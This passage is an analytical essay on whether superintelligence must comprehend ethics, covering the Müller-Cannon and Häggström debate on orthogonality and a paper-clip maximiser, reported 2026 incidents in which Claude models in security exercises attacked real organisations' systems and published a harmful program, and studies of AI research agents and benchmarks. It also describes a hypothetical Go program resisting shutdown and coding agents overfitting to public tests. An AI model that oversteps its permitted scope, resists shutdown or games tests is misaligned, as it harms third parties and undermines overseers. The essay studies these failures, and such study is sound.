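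Suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout. Go and chess programs have superhuman instrumental intelligence, yet they threaten nobody because they deal only with what happens on the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to find other ways to win, such as seizing more computers or disabling its opponents. Müller and Cannon say that it would then be stepping outside its "frame", the range of things it treats as relevant, and that this takes general intelligence. A foot soldier looks for good ways to follow his orders, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

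Now suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout the argument. An adult playing chess with a small child may remember that the point is for both of them to enjoy it and let the child win, or she may stop playing because something more important has come up. People can reflect on their goals and revise them in this way. Müller and Cannon think even someone brought up to count grains of sand could do so, and they see no reason why a superintelligence should be less capable of it.

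Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a vastly improved Go program. According to the usual argument, it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and even "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning". But it apparently could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that stabbing people hurts them and should therefore be avoided. Müller and Cannon find this line arbitrary because they see no reason why a program that can recognize that its power supply is relevant couldn't recognize that ethics is too.

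They do not conclude that AI is safe. A merely instrumental system could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly, and they think existential risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, including the ability to step outside a frame. For example, a Go program that noticed its power supply would still be working out how to win.

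He then argues that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since people can, and might sometimes do so, but would rarely revise it. It would have to judge any other goal by its present one, because that is the only standard it has. For example, a paper-clip maximiser that expects to make 10²⁰ paper clips if it keeps its goal, and a million if it switches to protecting ecosystems, would judge it better to keep its goal.

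There are exceptions. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paper-clip maximiser and threatens to destroy it, along with every paper clip the captor finds, unless it adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10¹⁷ paper clips. The maximiser switches goals because doing so leads to more paper clips.

In discussing the thoughts that the Go program supposedly can't have, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider any claim that people can, but more intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is also false that keeping a promise is, other things being equal, better than breaking it, and the program would reject that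 claim because it reasons well.

One could object that "better" does not mean that. Häggström concedes that if there is an objectively true morality, most of his reasoning might fail. Three things would have to hold:

- There are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's goals.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that discovers them will act on them.

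He doubts that all three are true, and philosophers dispute each of them. Even if they are true, people might not be safe. If the only thing that matters morally is total pleasure, a perfectly moral superintelligence might replace us with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

### The weakest step

The weakest step in Müller and Cannon's case is the inference from being able to reflect on goals to having goals that are safe for people. They show that a general intelligence could ask whether winning at Go is worth a human life, but not that it would answer as we would. Their evidence is that people reflect and change, but people who reflect start with sympathy, shame and a need for company, and they still arrive at very different goals. The orthogonality thesis is also compatible with an intelligent agent thinking about ethics, because the thesis is only that an agent's intelligence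 doesn't settle what it ultimately pursues.

Müller and Cannon discuss the possibility that a machine might know what is right without being moved by it, and they ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous. But a machine that lacks *moral* motivation may still have other kinds, and the Go program would still play to win.

Häggström's reply is also limited, because it works best for a machine that judges everything by one clear final goal. He admits that assuming such a goal is somewhat circular. People do not seem to have one, and it isn't obvious that language models do. A system with many loosely connected aims might well change some of them after reflection, because it could judge each by the others. This is only mildly reassuring, since it makes the system's eventual goals harder to predict.

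Müller and Cannon are right that the argument, as they state it, reaches its conclusion too quickly. Häggström defends that conclusion partly by counting any probability above zero as a risk. That is a very low standard, although he puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10%. Whether such a figure is reasonable depends on how training shapes goals in practice, and we can't learn that from either meaning of "intelligence".

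### Two ways to go wrong

A machine that does something terrible when given an innocent instruction may have misunderstood what people meant, or it may have understood and not cared. The results can look the same, and a machine that doesn't care may have reason to pretend it misunderstood.

Explaining what an instruction meant helps to distinguish a machine that misunderstood it from one that doesn't care. The first should change course. The second may change what it says but not what it does, unless the explanation also affects its chances of success. The employee at the call centre would keep hanging up however many talks he was given about customer service, but would stop if the company paid him differently.

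### Real systems that Claude took for simulated ones

In 2026 researchers could try something like this test on real failures. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during security exercises. Anthropic's longer assessment in September added a fourth incident. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional company's computer and find a secret piece of text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given it access. The instructions also did not specify which systems were off limits.

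Anthropic first thought that the models had attacked real targets because they misunderstood the situation and believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this diagnosis and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. A model's account of how it added 36 and 59, a much simpler case, had also been unreliable.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a harmful program in a public software library. It repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Early on, it reasoned that publishing the program in the real library would be unacceptable, but then decided that the library was probably fake. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model the evidence it had seen, piece by piece, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly read the evidence that way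 in only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then reran the model from points in the record after adding stronger signs that the systems were real. When they did this at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, the share of runs in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way, as one would expect from a machine that doesn't care. But a completely indifferent machine would also have carried on when a line in the record stated outright that the system was live on the public internet. In that case the model always abandoned that route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

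An unreleased research model spent much longer checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that the network was a replica. It attacked several outside systems before it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. Its stopping may have been luck, because in reruns from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When researchers added a statement to its reasoning that the situation was real, it stopped every time. It also gave up readily when the instructions let it abandon an impossible task without penalty. When asked afterwards whether its reasoning had been biased, it always at least partly agreed that it had.

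Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had almost the same name as the fictional one. The researchers added various pieces of evidence to the record and measured how often the model still acted on the company's system:

| Evidence added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
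|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| An explicit prohibition from the operator | 0% |

Proof that the company was real made no difference, since the model had already recognized that, but evidence that it had no permission changed its behavior a lot. Most of what it still did after seeing the notice was only reading. Permission seems to have affected what the model did, but it seems almost never to have considered whether it had any. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target by accident and tried eight times to give up the task, but the command for giving up did not work. It then attacked someone else's system, which it took to be part of the exercise.

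These models could recognise real systems and knew that attacking them was wrong, unlike the climate machine in Mitchell's argument, which is too obtuse to see what people want. They also differed from the paper-clip maximiser, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything, and clear enough information usually stopped them. Anthropic attributes their behaviour to recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which the models read the evidence in whatever way let them carry on. On the whole, this is closer to not caring than to not understanding, at least for Mythos 5, which behaved much like a buyer who suspects that goods are stolen and avoids asking.

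Queloz and Beckmann's distinction between depth and hold fits these cases well. The models understood enough, but their understanding had too little control over what they did, and that control weakened as they went on. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

The incidents also count against Loosemore. He expected that a system that knew its reasoning was fallible could not cling to a conclusion against the evidence, and that networks would be less rigid than logical machines. These models are networks, yet the research model acted on biased reasoning even though it could explain exactly how that reasoning was biased. Mitchell can fairly reply that these models don't refute her, because none of them is smarter than people in every respect. But they do show that a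 system can have the relevant common sense and fail to use it, which her argument assumes a superintelligence could not do.

Newer models behaved better when Anthropic simulated the situation. Mythos 5 did something seriously harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the results can't show how either would treat a real system that it had some reason to think was fake.

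## Which kind of general intelligence is likely to be built

The models that broke into real systems in 2026 understood a good deal about what they were doing, but nobody had decided how much they should understand. Developers train models to get results, and customers pay for results. How much future systems comprehend will depend on whether comprehension is the easiest way to get those results.

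### Predicting text

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that ordinary language-model training produces comprehension. Suppose a model has read a detective novel up to the last page, where the detective is about to name the murderer. To predict the name, the model has to follow the plot and work out what the clues imply. Much other text is similar, since the next line of a proof depends on mathematics and a patient's next sentence depends partly on the illness. Training that keeps improving a model's predictions should therefore lead it to model what the text is about. The compression reply to Block's lookup table supports this, because no network has room to memorise all the answers.

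A language model gains very little by solving the mystery in a detective novel. A novel of 100,000 words has about 130,000 tokens. If there are eight equally likely suspects, a model that hasn't solved the mystery gives the murderer's name a probability of 1/8, so its error on that word is ln 8, or about 2.1. Solving the mystery would reduce this almost to zero, but it would lower the average error over the whole book by only 0.000016 per token. Predicting punctuation slightly better could lower it more. A model might also predict the name fairly well by learning that the murderer is rarely the first suspect.

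Sutskever's argument works best for the late stages of training. Once a model has learned the easy regularities, more of its error comes from words that depend on the subject matter, and skill at following motives helps with millions of texts. The small network that learned to add modulo 113 also found its general rule late. But a large model could keep improving for a long time by adding more shortcuts, and Sutskever doesn't show when these will stop reducing its error.

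### Working alone

Companies want AI agents that can work for hours or days without help. Such agents meet situations nobody planned for, and they have to catch their own mistakes. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the job. The agent will finish 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its jobs. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, this rises to about 90%. Correcting errors and handling new cases are part of comprehension, so customers who want autonomy are also paying for some comprehension.

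*General agents contain world models* (2025) formalizes this argument. It proves that any agent that performs well enough at a sufficiently varied set of goals, including multi-step ones, must have learned an accurate model of how its environment responds to its actions. We can recover this model from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever sometimes turns on a red light. The agent will pull it 100 times, but must first choose whether to aim for at most 30 red lights or for more than 30. If we repeat this with other numbers and the agent switches its choice at around 40, it is acting as if the lever works about 40% of the time.

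That proof covers only environments the agent can observe completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that goals with just two subgoals are enough to recover a model.

So a general agent must have information about how its world works. But the theorem is about what someone could extract from the agent's choices, and a giant table listing the best action for every goal would also satisfy it. The argument that a real agent would have something better organised than a table still depends on the compression reply.

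Autonomous work may also require less understanding than it seems. A company can make the job more predictable, as warehouses do when they mark out routes for robots. It can also have a separate program check each step for mistakes, so that the agent only has to try again when the program finds one.

### One general capacity

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, argued in 2023 that general intelligence is a single capacity that a system either has or lacks. He compared it to a threshold in computing. A machine with a few very simple operations can run any program if it has enough time and memory, but a slightly less capable machine cannot. Ruthenis thinks minds have a similar threshold. Some can only adjust the concepts they already have, while others can form new concepts and keep building further concepts from those indefinitely. Humans did not evolve to understand particle physics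 or financial markets, yet they have modeled both. He argues that any system that must cope with a world much larger than itself needs the same ability.

If he is right, a dumb general intelligence would be very hard to build, if it is possible at all, because forming concepts to fit a new situation is close to what "comprehension" means.

Ruthenis thought that the language models of 2023 lacked this capacity. If you tell a model that the made-up word "vulpnftj" stands for −1, it can use the word in a sum. He suggested that it does this by filling a slot in a ready-made procedure for arithmetic, and that more abstract procedures for solving equations or doing mathematics have slots too. A model with enough of these procedures could handle almost anything without making a new one. He granted that such a model might, in the limit, be fully general, though he expected it to be extremely inefficient.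 A machine that worked this way would come close to being a dumb general intelligence.

He also cited language models' lack of scientific breakthroughs, but they have since made some. Either the models have crossed his threshold, or breakthroughs don't require crossing it. Critics of his view prefer the second explanation. People once thought that planning, playing strategic games and making art each needed a core of general intelligence, but engineers built systems that do all three without finding such a core.

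The threshold might also be real but less sharp than Ruthenis thinks. Suppose each new concept leads on average to *r* further concepts, each of those to *r* more, and so on. The total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

This is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 5 when *r* is 0.8, and 10 when *r* is 0.9, but it has no limit once *r* reaches 1. A system could therefore improve smoothly and still change dramatically at one point without gaining any new kind of mechanism.

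### Shortcuts and exams

Training rewards a shortcut as much as a sound method that scores the same, so it tends to produce whichever is easier to learn. This may be why KataGo and the orbit predictor did so well in ordinary conditions and badly outside them. Models take shortcuts in scientific work too. The company Pareto tested how well models learn from feedback when proposing experimental configurations. According to *introducing leapbench*, models that knew the scientific context leaned towards the choices most common in the literature, even when the feedback favoured a less common one.

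Favoring popular choices is a sensible habit to start with, since they are often popular for good reasons. Further training may also weaken the habit. Pareto trained a small model to learn more efficiently from feedback on 29 biology tasks, and the model then improved on 14 of 21 tasks it had not trained on, including some in education. This is modest evidence, since a fair coin would land heads at least 14 times in 21 flips about 9% of the time.

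A related argument concerns tests. In his memoir, the physicist Richard Feynman describes teaching students in Brazil in the early 1950s. He gave them strips of polarising film, which let through only light that vibrates in one direction, and asked how they could find out which direction that was. Nobody could answer, even when he suggested looking at the light reflected from the bay outside. They could recite the law for the polarisation of reflected light perfectly, but they didn't see that it applied to the water in the bay.

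The students had passed their exams because the exams required them to state the law. Developers compare versions of a model by test scores, so they may likewise end up selecting for whatever passes the tests.

Examiners can respond by changing the questions, as Feynman did. ARC-AGI-3 does this with unfamiliar games, and people who use a model at work give it new problems every day. This works well in fields where failure is obvious, such as software. Clients may not discover for years that legal or financial advice was bad, so a model in those fields could keep passing the wrong tests for a long time.

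### What observation leaves out

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, argues that learning from observation does not in general reveal what would happen if someone intervened. This would apply even to a model that took no shortcuts. A barometer falls before a storm, so a system with years of barometer and weather records could predict storms well. But the records alone would not show whether low readings cause storms, storms cause low readings, or something else causes both. Pushing the needle down by hand would cause a storm only in the first case.

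Thomas also argues that training only adjusts a network's weights within a fixed range of possibilities, limited by its architecture, its tokens and the length of text it can read. Following the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, Thomas holds that explanations come from guesswork and criticism, and that a general intelligence must be able to invent hypotheses of a kind it could not previously express. Thomas defines intelligence as efficiency at creating explanations, and so concludes that present AI systems often have "high competence but low intelligence". Like Chollet's, this definition is about how a system gains something new rather than what it can already do.

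Language models often seem to create explanations in conversation. Thomas thinks the intelligence comes from the user, who asks the revealing question, spots the errors, abandons unproductive conversations and publishes the rest.

The point about barometers is a correct and standard result about causation, but language models don't learn only from passive records. People write about what happened when they changed things, and models that practise by running code get feedback on the effects of their own actions. The point about a fixed range is weaker, because a fixed range can still be enormous. A model that writes and runs programs can express any hypothesis that a program can express, with no change to its weights. Thomas's description of borrowed intelligence fits Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof, but not the chain of theta lifts that Claude suggested.

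### Generate and test

Comprehension is less necessary if a system can make a great many attempts and recognise the successful ones. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, AlphaEvolve works as follows:

1. A person supplies instructions, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is another program that scores any solution.
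2. AlphaEvolve selects programs from its store and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes modified versions.
4. The evaluator runs the new versions and scores them.
5. The best working programs go into the store, with some allowance for variety, and the cycle starts again.

If the problem is to fit circles of the greatest total size into a square, the evaluator adds up their sizes and rejects any arrangement in which they overlap. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly used AlphaEvolve to improve programs that search for solutions, which need not contain a solution themselves. The system has also found better ways to multiply matrices and to schedule work in data centres.

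A little arithmetic explains when this pays. If each attempt costs *g* to generate and *c* to check, and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost of a success is

(*g* + *c*) ÷ *p*

Suppose a crude system succeeds once in a million attempts, and each attempt costs a hundredth of a cent, including the check on whether it worked. Each success then costs $100. A more insightful system that succeeds once in ten attempts, at $10 each, also costs $100 per success. If each check costs an extra $1,000, the cost per success rises to $10,100 for the insightful system and about $1 billion for the crude one. Insight is therefore optional when checking is cheap, but becomes very valuable as checking gets more expensive.

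*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science as fields that often lack cheap, clear ways to evaluate results. Mathematics and software have them, and AI has advanced especially fast in both.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 recorded runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve to find out how such systems make progress. The most common change was to adjust a number in the program. Changes to a program's overall structure were more likely to raise the score, but the systems spent less effort on them. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The researchers also took mathematical programs from the middle of runs and adjusted only their numbers, using a standard method and 24 trials. In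 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run.

They also found a version of the exam problem in programming contests. When they rescored the best programs with hidden tests, two of the four systems had overfitted to the public tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, a system lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests even though its public score had gone up.

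The language model brings programming skill to this search, even though the selection is as blind as in Darwinian evolution. Random changes would break nearly any program, but when Pelleriti and colleagues repeated the prompts that had led to 36 breakthroughs, the models almost always wrote a working program, typically one that achieved about three quarters of the original score in a different way.

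People contribute too. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. People may contribute less in the future. *AgentDiscover* (2026) contrasts AlphaEvolve, in which people design the search loop and the model only proposes candidates, with a newer system in which an agent runs the search itself.

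### Choosing experiments

An experiment in machine learning can occupy an expensive chip for hours, so researchers can't try everything. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models choose experiments when compute is limited. They wrote eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist harmful prompts, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers.

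The model does only the researcher's job. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model then chooses the next experiment. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or after five days. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task. They paid 24 experts, at least two for each task, to study the relevant literature before they began. The experts had the same coding agent and limits, but no AI help in designing experiments.

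Their main measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed

to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2.

| Model | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| o1 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.68 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 |

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while a run with an expert cost $9,123.

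These results are hard to explain as blind search, because there is time for only 40 experiments if each takes an hour. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments in advance. The best predictions closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the last score and the limit set by random variation. On the causal account, this is partial but real understanding.

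Some results also suggest shallowness. The strongest experts first measured how much a result varied when nothing was changed, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts were not tested on this harder version.

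Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. They think the models have advanced mainly through shallow and moderate optimisation, and that progress may slow if it comes to require new ideas. But by the same analysis, 20% of the experts' submissions tuned known methods, 72% combined them and 8% modified them, so the experts invented nothing either, perhaps because the tasks didn't require it.

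TasteVal gives the model its problem, but choosing a problem is a different skill. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. AI graders and doctoral students blindly compared these proposals with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political scientist. They usually preferred the 2026 models' methods to Snyder's, but mostly found the models' questions less valuable than his.

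The human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were good, so although this seems to show that the models don't understand what matters in politics, it is unclear what they failed to grasp. Experts sometimes agree more. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, looking for cases where people agree, and estimates that researchers would share the test's verdicts 77% of the time, which is still a far noisier target than whether a program runs.

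### Savants and strange intelligence

The philosopher Susan Schneider objects to the usual view that AI will progress from narrow systems to human level and then to superintelligence. She describes "savant" systems, such as language models, that are far better than people at some things and far worse at others. She points out that to match a normal human exactly, language models would have to become worse at many things as well as better at others.

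In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) go further and deny that intelligence has a single scale. A system can have countless goals in countless environments, and there is no neutral way to decide how much each should count. Suppose one system scores 90 at proving theorems and 20 at interpreting everyday scenes, and another scores 60 at both. If the two skills count equally, the second system is ahead by 60 to 55. If theorems count for 70%, the first is ahead by 69 to 60.

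Human intelligence has been called "familiar" and AI "strange". An intelligence is familiar to the degree that it resembles ours in what it does or how it does it. A strange intelligence may combine superhuman insight with mistakes that few people would make, even within one field. A bizarre error therefore doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. A high IQ score also doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that people with high scores usually have.

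This advice is good for single errors but less helpful for errors that persist. KataGo, for example, kept losing to new versions of the circular attack, which showed a problem with its method and not just an isolated blind spot.

We can also rank some systems without a scale. A system that scored 95 at theorems and 70 at scenes would beat both others however we weighted the skills. Defining superintelligence requires only this kind of comparison, made field by field. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that the concept makes sense but think superintelligence is unlikely, because we will probably remain better in some areas than machines built so differently from us.

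Their view leaves open whether such systems comprehend, because a strange method, meaning one unlike a person's, can be deep or shallow. The network that adds by turning round circles uses a strange but deep method, while a bag of shortcuts is strange and shallow. But if abilities vary so much between fields, comprehension probably does too, and the question has to be answered separately for each field. Marcus's phrase "broad, shallow intelligence" suggests a uniformity that real systems may not have.

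### What would count against each view

| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text requires understanding | Models that predict text better also cope better with unusual cases | Much better prediction with no improvement on unusual cases |
| Autonomy rewards understanding | Agents that work alone for longest are best at diagnosing their own errors | Agents that finish long jobs only by retrying until an automatic test passes |
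| There is one general capacity | The ability to form new concepts arrives in all fields together | It arrives in one field after another |
| Training finds shortcuts | Repairing one failure leaves similar failures in place | A repair that also fixes cases unlike those in the new training |
| Tests select for passing tests | Scores fall when strangers write the questions | Equally good scores on new kinds of test |
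| Observation yields no explanations | Models create no new explanatory theory unless people guide them | A model that proposes such a theory and designs the experiments to test it |
| AI is strange intelligence | People stay ahead at some intellectual tasks | A system that beats people at nearly all of them |

AI models produced major mathematical proofs while they were still careless about whether an experimental result was just noise, which fits the idea of strange intelligence better than the idea that intelligence is a single capacity. Their near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 counts against the strong form of the test-selection argument and removes one of the advantages people had over AI.

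The most likely general intelligence in the near future is therefore one that comprehends some fields much better than others. Its developers will have little reason to insist on comprehension where results are easy to check, as long as many attempts and a good evaluator produce the same results. They will gain much more from a system that can predict the likely outcome when each attempt is expensive, as in drug trials. A system with almost no comprehension in any field would be at a severe disadvantage in such work, unless people made the difficult choices for it.
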